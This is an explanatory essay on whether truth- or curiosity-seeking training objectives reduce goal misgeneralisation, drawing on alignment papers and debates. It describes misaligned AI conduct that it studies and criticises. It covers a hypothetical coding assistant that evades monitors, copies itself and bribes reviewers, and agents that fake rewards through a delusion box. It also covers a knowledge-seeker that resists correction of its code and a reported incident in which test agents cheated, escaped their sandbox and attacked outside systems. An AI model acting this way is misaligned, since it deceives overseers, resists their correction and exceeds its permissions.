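# Does Training AI to Understand the World Reduce Goal Misgeneralisation?

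## What it means to train an AI to understand the world

AI systems learn from data and feedback, and their developers choose what the feedback rewards. Most leading systems now learn at least partly from rewards for completing tasks or for giving answers that people rate highly. Some researchers and company founders think an AI trained to seek truth, or to understand the world, would be safer because it would be less likely to end up pursuing a goal nobody intended. Critics reply that training often fails to give an AI the goal its designers intended, a failure called *goal misgeneralisation*, so choosing a better-sounding goal changes little.

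### From training objective to learned goal

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training feeds the network examples, scores its outputs, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The scoring rule is called the *training objective*. For a language model, the first stage of training usually scores how well the network predicts the next piece of a text. In a later stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model answers or acts, and training makes behaviour that earned reward more likely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as a search through possible policies (rules for what to do in each situation) for one that collects the most reward.

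The training score depends only on what the model does in the training situations. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that two settings of the parameters can therefore both score well on the training data and still behave differently on new data. Which of them training produces depends on chance, such as the random starting values, and on which solutions the network and algorithm tend to favour.

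The *learned goal*, meaning the outcome that a trained model's behaviour tends to bring about, is therefore distinct from the training objective. Using the term need not imply that the model has desires. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, behaviour is consistent with a goal if it amounts to doing that task well without further tuning. The network does not have to represent the goal internally, and several goals can fit the same behaviour.

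In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) define goal misgeneralisation statistically. They compare how probable a model's behaviour in a new environment would be if it came from an agent pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if it came from a "device", a policy with no objective. If the behaviour is more probable under the agent explanation, but the model earns little of the intended reward, R, then the model is acting as though it were maximising some other reward, R′.

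In their best-known example of goal misgeneralisation, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on video game levels where a coin always lay at the far right, and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level as competently as before. The reward had been correct, but the agent had learned the goal "go to the end".

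Goal misgeneralisation happens when a model trained with a correct reward stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Researchers call situations unlike those in the training data *out of distribution*. The end of the level was a *proxy*, something that coincided with the intended goal in training but may not match it later. Proxies can be less artificial than this one. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when the user always met friends in restaurants. Booking a restaurant and arranging what the user preferred earned the same reward until the pandemic, when a restaurant was no longer what the user preferred.

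### Bad rewards and plain incompetence

A badly specified reward is a different fault, one in the designers' scoring rule. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a case in which human supervisors rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping, so the supervisors rewarded it. The paper also gives a hypothetical case in which a model rewarded for novel scientific findings might get the most reward by falsifying data. A reward for discovery can be as badly specified as a reward for sales, and that problem comes before any question of misgeneralisation.

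In practice the two faults can be hard to tell apart. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave a user detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected that it had learned to "be informative" from training on mostly innocent questions, which would make this goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so the raters might have rewarded the harmful answer, and Shah and colleagues did not decide between the two explanations.

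Incompetence is easier to recognise than goal misgeneralisation. In another experiment that Shah and colleagues describe, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed skilfully and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe each one. An agent that stands still scores about zero, and the competent agent with the wrong goal scored much lower. This is the main reason safety researchers treat goal misgeneralisation as a separate problem.

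Definitions of goal misgeneralisation differ in how capable the model must be. Shah and colleagues require that the model could also have achieved the intended goal in the new setting, at least after a little tuning; Langosco's team does not. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition than either. The model must behave optimally for the training objective in every training situation, then optimally for some other objective in the new ones, while falling far short on the original. Real networks are unlikely to meet this definition exactly, but it allows theorems to be proved.

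### Three readings of the claim

"Train it to understand the world" can mean at least three things, and they call for different systems.

(a) Developers build an *agent*, a system that chooses actions for their outcomes, and make knowledge its *final goal*, meaning that it pursues knowledge for its own sake. Elon Musk is the best-known proponent. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* (Shin, 2023) reports that, soon after founding xAI, Musk said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking".

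(b) Developers build a *predictor*, a system that learns only to explain data. It outputs probabilities or explanations and is not meant to choose them for their effects. The leading advocate is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has proposed a design called Scientist AI.

(c) Developers train a model as usual but tell it, in prompts or training documents, that its purpose is truth. This changes the *framing* but not the rewards.

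The first two use a *world-understanding objective*, which scores knowledge, prediction or explanation instead of completed tasks. They differ in whether training rewards the system for the consequences of what it does. An agent rewarded for learning has to act to learn, such as by going somewhere, opening something or running an experiment, and training strengthens the actions that led to reward. Bengio's predictor must never be rewarded for consequences. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes honestly predicting what agents will do from being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence events. It rules out any training in which the effects of deployed answers help to adjust or select the model.

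If a curious game-playing agent pursues the wrong goal, that is evidence about (a) but little evidence about (b). Likewise, a safety proof for the predictor does not apply to a curious agent, because the proof's premises exclude such agents. Bengio's team also excludes agentic systems that use the predictor as a component, human misuse, and harm from honest mistakes.

Reading (c) is even further from training an AI to understand the world. Suppose a company rewards a chatbot for pleasing its users and also instructs it to seek the truth. If the chatbot then misbehaves, we learn something about instructions or about rewards for pleasing people, but not what a world-understanding objective would have done. The same is true if it behaves well. An experiment that changes only the wording of the instructions can show that wording matters, which is worth knowing, but it can't show the effect of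 changing the objective, because both arms have the same one.

### Accuracy and honesty

All three readings depend on the word "truth", which conflates *accuracy* (saying what is true) with *honesty* (saying what one believes).

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) includes a test item about the United States poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4 per cent. Suppose a model gives that figure whenever someone asks neutrally, but writes "below 5 per cent" when a client wants a flattering press statement. Its belief is accurate, but its press statement is dishonest. A second model that believes the rate was 9 per cent, and says so to everyone, is honest but inaccurate. "Belief" here means only the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pressures it to lie, so the test doesn't depend on whether machines have beliefs in the human sense.

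Across 27 language models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy tended to rise with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60). Those models date from early 2025 or before. A more recent evaluation in Dutch, *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), found a weak tendency for accuracy and honesty to rise together, although GPT-5 came first on factual accuracy and last on honesty. Both studies show that a more accurate model can be less honest, but they compare finished products that differ in dozens of ways, so they cannot identify which part of training is responsible.

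The difference matters for training because developers can reward a true answer when they know the truth, but they can't directly see what a model believes. Rewarding true answers therefore may not make a model honest. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label in training is right, the model may learn to report either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. Both policies score the same until the model meets code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to spot, so rewarding only true answers doesn't determine which goal the model learns. Friedl and colleagues say their analysis also applies to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI, so this worry, at least, carries over from one reading to another.

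*Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) discusses the concern that an honesty rule requiring only that statements match beliefs would favour systems that come to hold convenient false beliefs, known as "strategic delusion". In the 2026 paper on the predictor, Bengio and colleagues use "honest" in a more demanding sense. The predictor's probabilities must be calibrated (things it rates at 70 per cent should happen about 70 per cent of the time), and answers must be chosen without regard to how useful their effects would be. Such a predictor can still be wrong if its data are poor or its starting assumptions are bad.

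### From a wrong goal to loss of control

*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), similarly describes humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Other definitions are looser. An AI system with a wrong goal is one possible cause, but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people could also lose control in many ways that involve no misaligned system.

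The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names three conditions for the severe scenarios. The system must be capable of undermining control, it must have a propensity to do so, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. Goal misgeneralisation is one way this propensity can arise.

Shah and colleagues tell a story about a programming assistant whose developers reward code changes that human reviewers approve by clicking a "merge" button. The assistant learns the goal of getting people to click the button. For a long time the best way to do that is to write good code, so nobody notices a problem. Then, from reading the internet, it works out that it is a neural network, that researchers monitor it, and that they will shut it down if it behaves badly. It also finds other ways to get clicks: it runs hidden copies of itself, steals money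 and bribes the reviewers. Avoiding its overseers' notice becomes an *instrumental goal*, something it pursues only as a means, because a system that has been shut down gets no clicks. Shah and colleagues call the story implausible as written, but know of no technical reason that rules out a catastrophe of this kind.

Better understanding of the world made this assistant dangerous. Ngo and colleagues explain the mechanism with a planning system in two parts, one that predicts what each action will lead to and another that rates the predicted results. Improving the first part normally reduces blunders, but if the second part is biased, the same improvement makes the system better at reaching the wrong outcome. Under reading (a), the agent would likewise use the knowledge it gathers to pursue whatever goal it had actually learned. Reading (b) is meant to avoid this problem by leaving out the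 second part, so its safety depends on whether training produces one anyway.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the empirical evidence for goal misgeneralisation "weakly plausible". The rating grades the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely the danger is.

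### What a decisive test would look like

A decisive test would take equally capable systems, train them on different objectives, and put them in the same unfamiliar situations.

The systems being compared should first be equally capable, because one that cannot carry out a harmful plan will look harmless. A more knowledgeable system can also look more honest merely because it gets more facts right, a confusion that Ren and colleagues warn about. Ideally the systems would start from the same network and use the same data and computing budget. The experimenters would also check that each system could do the intended task in the new situations, after brief tuning if necessary. Otherwise they could not tell a wrong goal from a missing skill.

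Only the training objective should then differ, with one arm rewarded for completing tasks and another given a world-understanding objective. A separate comparison should test framing by keeping the rewards identical and varying the stated purpose. The predictor is hard to include because it takes no actions. A fixed program could choose actions using each system's forecasts, but the result would then depend partly on the program.

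A test for goal misgeneralisation needs many unfamiliar situations in which pursuing the intended goal leads to different behaviour from pursuing the proxies available in training. These situations must be chosen without knowing which systems will fail in them. Most existing demonstrations don't meet this standard. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples show that it can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. The closest model for a better test is *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trained agents in many different ways and ran each through a large set of unfamiliar environments.

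Even a careful version would not fully reproduce conditions outside the laboratory. None of the studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed scored high on external validity, the degree to which findings hold outside the experiment. They suspect that no responsible experiment could score high for the most dangerous behaviours, because a fully realistic test of whether a system escapes control would have to give it a real chance to escape.

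## Theory: agents whose final goal is knowledge

Even if training produced an agent that pursued knowledge for its own sake, the agent might still be dangerous. Theorists have examined this possibility using idealised agents that have exactly the goals their designers gave them. Whether training can install such a goal is a separate problem.

Ring and Orseau (2011) compared four such agents in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Each is a variant of AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfectly rational learner. The agent considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and gives each a weight, written ρ, for how plausible it is in advance. It discards any program whose output disagrees with what it observes. It then calculates the expected utility of each available action across the remaining programs and takes the action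 with the highest total. No real computer could do all this, but the idealisation is useful because if such an agent does something undesirable, the fault must lie in its goal rather than in a lack of intelligence.

### Four agents and a delusion box

A utility function gives a number, u(h), to each history h of actions and observations. Ring and Orseau's agents have different utility functions and look ahead in different ways:

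- The reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. Its utility u(h) is the latest reward, and it adds up the rewards over a fixed number of future steps.
- The goal-seeking agent gets u(h) = 1 at the moment its observations show that it has reached its goal, and 0 at every other time. Each step of delay halves the value of getting there.
- The prediction-seeking agent gets u(h) = 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, and 0 when it doesn't. It looks ahead as far as the reward-seeker does.
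- The knowledge-seeking agent has u(h) = −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total weight of all the programs that still fit the history. It cares about this number at one point a fixed distance in the future.

The last definition is less obvious than the others. If the agent starts with eight equally plausible worlds, each with a weight of 1/8, and its observations rule out six, ρ(h) falls from 1 to 1/4 and its utility rises from −1 to −1/4. The agent therefore does best by making observations that rule out as many worlds as it can.

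Ring and Orseau then gave all four agents a way to cheat by altering their own observations. The *delusion box* sits between the world and the agent, and transforms each observation using a program the agent writes. At first the program passes everything through unchanged. The box represents all the ways an AI could control what reaches its sensors. A robot with a camera could tape a photograph over the lens, and an advanced AI would probably find many subtler methods.

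The reward-seeker can set the box to show a reward of 1 for ever. It isn't certain that a box exists, so let P(DB) be the probability it gives to that, and let r be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Trying to use the box is worth at least P(DB) × 1, since the trick works whenever there is a box. If the agent leaves the box alone, it earns r in the worlds that contain one. In worlds without one, Ring and Orseau generously assume that it earns the maximum of 1. Leaving the box alone is therefore worth at most

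P(DB) × r + (1 − P(DB)) × 1 = 1 − P(DB) × (1 − r).

The agent will use the box once P(DB) exceeds this amount, which rearranges to

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r).

An agent that averages half the maximum reward (r = 0.5) will start cheating by the time it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. For a more successful agent with r = 0.9, the threshold is about 91 per cent. These thresholds don't offer much protection, because the agent can bring P(DB) as close to 1 as it likes by exploring, as *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) points out.

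*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents a small working demonstration in which an agent searched a maze for a tile that dispensed rewards. Another tile let the agent modify itself so that everything it perceived was maximally rewarding. As soon as that tile came within its planning range of six steps, the agent abandoned the search and went straight to it. Afterwards, it had no reason to do anything useful.

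The goal-seeker also cheats if faking success is quicker than achieving it. Suppose it needs five steps to reach the goal honestly, but two to use a box that shows it observations in which the goal is complete. Each step halves the value of success, so the agent will use the box once it thinks there is more than a 1 in 8 chance that the box exists.

The prediction-seeker matters more here, because "predict everything correctly" sounds like a reasonable definition of understanding the world. The easiest way to meet that goal is to make everything predictable, so once this agent believes it has a delusion box, it sets the box to produce a constant signal and all its predictions come true. It will probably discover the box before it has understood much else. An ideal predictor makes fewer mistakes before learning a fact that was more plausible to begin with, and "there is some kind of delusion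 box" is true in many more possible worlds than any full description of the actual one. This result doesn't count directly against Bengio's Scientist AI, because Ring and Orseau's agent acts in order to make its predictions come true, and Bengio's design is supposed to exclude that.

Only the knowledge-seeker has no lasting use for the box. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained that an agent can't put new knowledge into its surroundings, because it already knows whatever it would put there. In the formal version, the signal from the box is the same whatever the world outside it is like, so the signal can't rule out any of the worlds that contain a box. Real observations can rule out some of these worlds, which leaves the agent with a lower ρ(h).

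These arguments are informal. Ring and Orseau call them "statements" and "arguments" to distinguish them from theorems and proofs, and Hibbard agrees that the proofs are incomplete. Ring and Orseau claim only that the knowledge-seeker won't use the box *consistently*, so it might still try it. They argue this for a version of the agent that chooses its actions with full knowledge of the world, and only expect the learning version to behave similarly. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) does prove that a knowledge-seeker explores its world optimally in the long run, but optimal exploration doesn't guarantee safety.

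Curiosity is also probably not the only protection against self-deception. Orseau told Muehlhauser that knowledge might be the only non-trivial goal that an agent can't fake, but Hibbard suggests calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its raw observations. Hibbard gives the example of his own dogs, which are out of sight, probably resting in the kitchen. Hibbard cares how they actually are, and so would avoid any delusion that got in the way of knowing. An agent built like this could care about dogs, or people, and still refuse the box. Hibbard demonstrates the idea with two examples but no general proof, and designers would have to specify in advance what the agent should look for in its model. If the approach works, though, agents with many different goals could avoid deceiving themselves about the world.

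### Why a knowledge-seeker tries to survive

Ring and Orseau next let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so the agent, immortal until now, can in effect die.

The reward-seeker with a delusion box already has perfect reward, and can lose it only if its code is changed. Under some simplifying conditions, its best behaviour is exactly that of an agent whose sole goal is to preserve itself. The knowledge-seeker, by contrast, has to keep investigating, because it learns nothing from survival alone. But it can choose informative actions only while its code is intact, so it also tries to prevent changes, which makes survival an instrumental goal. Ring and Orseau say the threat of death makes this agent "somewhat more timorous", and conclude that it may be the best kind to use for artificial general intelligence, because it behaves as its designers specified.

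This reassurance is limited. In this model, an engineer who corrects the agent's code, like an accident that corrupts it, replaces the agent with something that may seek knowledge less well or not at all. An agent that understood this would have a reason to resist the engineer, which is one route to loss of control.

The same reasoning applies to many other goals. In a 2016 talk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as *AI Alignment*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares this to travel. Whether you are going to Toronto or Tokyo, you begin by getting a car to the airport. An agent whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and one whose goal is to make as many diamonds as possible would both benefit from having more resources, more computing power and better reasoning, and from not being shut off. They would also benefit from keeping their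 goals, since an agent whose goal has changed will stop working towards the old one.

Knowledge doesn't look like an exception. If anything, a knowledge-seeker has more direct uses for these things than a paperclip-maker does. It could use computers to analyse what it has seen, and energy and materials to build instruments and run experiments. It would also gain from entering places where people would prefer it not to go, because it knows little about those places.

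### Surprise and information gain

The 2011 knowledge-seeker had another defect, which Orseau acknowledged in the interview with Muehlhauser. It worked properly only in deterministic worlds, where the same actions always lead to the same results. In a world with randomness it might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

A fair coin illustrates the problem. The *surprise* of an observation, measured in bits, is −log₂ of the probability the agent assigned to it beforehand. Each outcome of a fair coin toss has a probability of one half, so every toss produces one bit of surprise, however long the agent watches. The 2011 agent represents a random world as a large collection of deterministic ones, each with a fixed sequence of heads and tails. Every toss eliminates about half of them, so the agent's utility rises as if it had discovered something.

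*Information gain* instead measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs about what kind of world it is in. The formula compares the new probability of each possible world with the old one:

information gain = sum over worlds of (new probability) × log₂(new probability / old probability).

Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that a coin is fair or has two heads. If the first toss comes up tails, the coin must be fair, and the agent gains one bit of information. If it comes up heads, the probability of two heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of only about 0.08 bits. Before the toss, the agent expects tails with probability 1/4, so the expected gain is about 0.31 bits. After the first tails, every toss still brings a full bit of surprise but no more information about which coin it is. If the agent instead begins with no idea of the coin's bias, the expected gain never reaches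 zero, but after a thousand tosses the expected gain from the next one is less than a thousandth of a bit.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) distinguishes "entropy-seeking" agents, which seek surprising observations and so get distracted by noise, from "information-seeking" agents, which try to find out which world they are in. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, defined the information-seeking agent and showed that it doesn't count noise as information. This agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it never takes, and avoids traps it could not escape. Aslanides compared the two types in a grid with one tile that produced random observations. The entropy-seeking agents found the tile and stayed there, while the information-seeking agent explored the rest of the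 grid.

This repair matters for safety because an agent that loses interest in a coin once it understands the coin will lose interest in other things for the same reason. The expected information from any particular question can't exceed the agent's initial uncertainty about it. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an "inquisitive" agent designed so that the probability of it following an exploratory plan falls to zero as the plan's expected information gain falls to zero.

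The repair also doesn't remove every way of cheating. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed a related goal, which rewards an agent for finding shorter descriptions of its data. Scientific theories do this, since a few laws can summarise an enormous number of observations. Yudkowsky recalls, in the MIRI talk, asking Schmidhuber about a machine that encrypts a long stream of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. The stream looks random until the key makes a very short description possible. An agent could earn enormous reward by building such machines while learning nothing about the rest of the universe.

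This somewhat weakens Orseau's claim that nobody can fake knowledge. The agent can't surprise itself with something it already knows, but it can build a device that picks a key at random and hides it. Orseau's ideal agent is partly protected because it has unlimited computing power and would crack the code by itself, which a real machine would not do. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) makes the broader point that something can be interesting by Schmidhuber's measure without being interesting to people. A formal definition of curiosity may therefore reward some activity nobody intended, as a badly specified reward for any other task can.

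### Would a curious AI find people worth keeping?

The most popular argument for a curious AI is that people are interesting, so an AI whose goal was knowledge would have reason to preserve them. This argument doesn't depend on any of the mathematics above.

Schmidhuber, who has worked on "artificial curiosity" since 1990, argued in The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017) that advanced AIs would be "super interested in us", but only as long as they did not understand life and civilisation. In the long run they would be more interested in one another, and would move into space, where there is about a billion times more sunlight than on Earth, and have little to do with people. Schmidhuber added that people are much smarter than frogs, yet there are still plenty of frogs. *Falling Walls*, an essay by Schmidhuber in Scientific American from the same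 year, predicts that some AIs will stay fascinated with life, at least until they fully understand it, but most will turn to the opportunities in space and transform the solar system with self-replicating robot factories.

So Schmidhuber doesn't promise lasting protection. Only some AIs would have this interest, and it may be temporary. In the long run, he expects people to be safe mainly because the machines go elsewhere.

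Elon Musk was more optimistic, saying in July 2023 that a maximally curious AI would be "pro-humanity" because humanity is "much more interesting than not", just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He also thought making an AI curious was better than programming morality into it, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use, and an AI that had learned what is good might flip to the opposite. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted and replied to these remarks in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023).

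Alexander's shortest reply is that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly. Being interested in something is different from wanting it to flourish. A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or it might want to study both, using half of humanity as a control group. It might keep people in tanks and experiment on them. Musk's comparison with Mars gives the AI a reason to prefer a world with people to an empty one, but no reason to care how those people live.

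Alexander also replies that the AI's interest in people would run out. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of contented rats, Alexander notes, but went back to less pleasant experiments once they had seen what happened. The theory supports this reply, because an information-seeker values people for what it has yet to learn from them, and that amount shrinks as it learns. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, similarly treat something as interesting to the extent that it promises further progress. People do keep changing and inventing things, so they might remain a source of new information for a long time. But the AI would have to keep learning more from them than it could by using the same resources in some other way.

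Alexander also doubts that studying people requires leaving their society intact. An AI might dissect a few thousand of them, work out the basic principles and run simulations, perhaps crude ones like the citizens in the computer game SimCity if those took fewer resources. This reply is a little weaker, because a simulation can only be as good as the theory behind it, and an AI that didn't yet understand people would need real people to check its results against. It would also have a reason not to destroy a source of data it could never replace. That might justify keeping some people, or detailed scans of them, but hardly eight billion people living in freedom and comfort.

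One of Alexander's objections fails against the repaired agent. If curiosity meant a taste for complexity, an AI might prefer random noise to people, since noise is more complex. An agent that seeks information wouldn't, because it would learn nothing from noise. But Alexander offers this as an example of a wider worry, that for most formal definitions of curiosity, something boring will satisfy the definition better than people do. Yudkowsky's encryption machine is another example.

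Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence whose overriding concern was truth would be deadly, because keeping people happy, healthy and free is an inefficient way to produce truths. Farms, houses and power stations take up land and energy that could support laboratories and computers. The argument would hold even if people stayed interesting for ever, because they would be safe only if they had more scientific value than anything the AI could put in their place.

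Schmidhuber makes a similar argument in *The Hindu* against the premise of *The Matrix*, in which machines live off the energy of human brains. He points out that a brain produces about thirty watts, and keeping the person alive takes much more. If people are an inefficient source of energy, they may well be an inefficient source of knowledge too.

Schmidhuber would presumably answer that Earth is too small to be worth fighting over. This is somewhat persuasive, since a machine that could easily reach the rest of the solar system would gain little by taking Earth as well. But it would have to build its first factories and power plants on Earth before it could leave. Later, if knowledge were its only goal, even a small gain would be a reason to take the planet, unless the losses from fighting people for it outweighed that gain. The comparison with frogs is also not very reassuring, since Schmidhuber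 concedes in the same interview that people have accidentally exterminated many species.

The resource argument also assumes that the AI is powerful enough to take what it wants and has no other goal that gives people any weight. An agent that wanted knowledge and also cared about people might leave them alone, but mainly because it cared about them. Alexander similarly concludes that understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI but can't be the whole plan for making one safe. Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders, because Musk could order it to be as curious as possible and still tell it to stop if it started vivisecting people.

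### The Riemann hypothesis and goals without limits

An agent pursuing knowledge can harm people even when its question has nothing to do with them. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, suggested that a machine built to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, might seize the Earth's resources to build more computers. In the Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, the machine converts all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and wipes out humanity as a side effect, without any hostility towards people.

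In November 2026, people proved the hypothesis with the help of AI. So the problem did not need a planet's worth of computers, and an AI can help answer a deep question without seizing anything.

Minsky worried about a machine with a single final goal and the freedom to pursue it by any means. An AI can help people with a proof without having that proof as its single final goal, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how Minsky's machine would behave.

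Earlier in 2026, some tasks in an OpenAI evaluation called ExploitGym were, by mistake, impossible to solve legitimately. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated what followed. They found that more than 1,200 AI agents had set up an unauthorised message board to coordinate their cheating, and that hundreds had broken out of their test environment and attacked outside computer systems. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said the agents had also worked hard to get better internet infrastructure because it might be generally useful. These agents were trying to pass tests and had not been given the goal of understanding the universe, but they still looked for resources that their limited tasks did not call for.

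"Understand the universe" is a much larger goal than "prove the Riemann hypothesis". A mathematician can stop when the proof is finished and checked, but an agent trying to understand the universe will always have another star to measure or another experiment to run, and more computing power will nearly always help. Developers could avoid some of the danger of such an open-ended goal by giving the agent a specific question, a fixed budget and a rule for when to stop, though these limits would be just as useful for agents with goals other than knowledge.

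## Theory: why a model may learn a goal other than the one trained for

Ring and Orseau could simply write a goal into their imaginary agents. Developers of a neural network can choose only its training objective. Critics of truth-seeking AI argue that this leaves the learned goal open, for three reasons:

1. Many different goals would lead a model to behave in the same way during training, and so would earn the same reward.
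2. Training strengthens or weakens behaviour. It doesn't inspect the goal that produced the behaviour.
3. The choice among the candidate goals therefore depends on the built-in tendencies of the network and the training algorithm, known as *inductive biases*, and these may favour a goal that nobody intended.

If all three conditions are true, a model can get a perfect score in training and still have the wrong goal. None of the conditions depends on what the objective is, so the argument applies to training for truth as much as to training for profit.

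### Red doors and button presses

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the argument its standard form. The paper is about networks that search, which means they consider possible plans, score each one against an internal objective and choose the best. It calls the training objective the *base objective* and the network's internal objective the *mesa-objective*. *Outer alignment* is the problem of making the base objective match what the designers want, and *inner alignment* is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. A perfect mathematical definition of curiosity would solve only outer alignment, because a network trained on it could still learn a different objective.

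Two lines express the difficulty. Let θ stand for the network's parameters and π(θ) for the policy it follows when it has those parameters. Then, in words,

θ\* = the θ whose policy π(θ) scores highest on the base objective

π(θ) = the policy that scores highest on the mesa-objective inside the network.

Training scores a network on its policy, not on the mesa-objective behind it, so two networks with different mesa-objectives get the same score if they behave in the same way.

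One of the paper's examples works like the coin game. Every door in the training mazes is red, so an agent rewarded for reaching doors may learn to reach red things instead.

Varying the colour of the doors would fix this example, but data that could in principle show what the reward depends on don't always help. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, with no other way to light it. The agent is rewarded for the light, not the press, and a careful observer could work this out because the reward arrives ten seconds after each press. But an agent that wants light and an agent that wants button presses will both press the button as often as they can. Training scores only what they do, so it can't distinguish between them.

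### Why a proxy might be easier to learn

So far the argument shows only that a model could learn a wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons to expect that training will often favour a proxy.

A model may learn a proxy for the trained goal because proxies save computation. A child who cared only about passing on genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces the chance of reproducing twenty years later. Simply disliking pain is much quicker. Proxies may also take less information to specify. Many wrong goals fit the training data and few right ones do, so some of the wrong ones are likely to be simpler. Finally, training improves a network in small steps and keeps whatever helps immediately. A network can pursue a proxy by modelling how its actions affect the proxy, but to pursue the real objective it may also have to model how the proxy affects the objective,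 which is useless until the first part works.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar case in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. A squirrel hoards nuts because it has an urge to, not because it plans to survive the winter and breed in spring. Evolution could produce the urge long before it could produce a brain capable of such a plan. Similarly, they expect gradient descent, the step-by-step method that adjusts a network's parameters, to pick up whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour.

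The comparison with evolution has limits. *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on it instead of a testable theory. Hubinger and colleagues themselves call it only an evocative analogy, and say there is no complete theory of when a network will learn a proxy. Evolution shows that a selection process can produce intelligent creatures that don't share its "objective", but we can't infer from it how often gradient descent will do the same.

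Another of their examples shows how a more accurate picture of the world can end good behaviour. A cleaning robot wants to minimise the amount of stuff in existence, and it cleans well because it wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. Once it learns what happens to the dirt, it has no reason to clean. If it learns this during training, its score falls and training can correct it. It is dangerous if the robot learns this only after training has ended. Teaching a model a great deal about the world early on might therefore expose some wrong goals while developers can still address them.

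### Rewarding what looks like curiosity

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander applied the argument to Musk's plan. In his example, the company rewards an AI for every action that seems curious and punishes it for every other action. After many rounds, the AI uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to Neptune's moons. It passes every test of curiosity anyone can think of.

Alexander then describes two goals the AI might have learned, both consistent with the same record of exploration. The first is to know the nature and position of every atom in the solar system, giving more weight to the ones people find interesting. That would explain Guatemala and Neptune, but a powerful enough AI could achieve this goal by emptying the solar system, since it would then know every fact about what was there. The second is to satisfy a curiosity about things that exist but not about things that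 don't exist yet. An AI with this goal might forbid people to have children, because children would make the world more complicated.

Rewarding an AI for information gain itself, instead of for acts that look curious, would be a better training objective, but the AI could still learn a proxy for it. If unfamiliar places always contained useful information during training, an AI whose goal was to reach unfamiliar places would score just as well as one whose goal was to learn.

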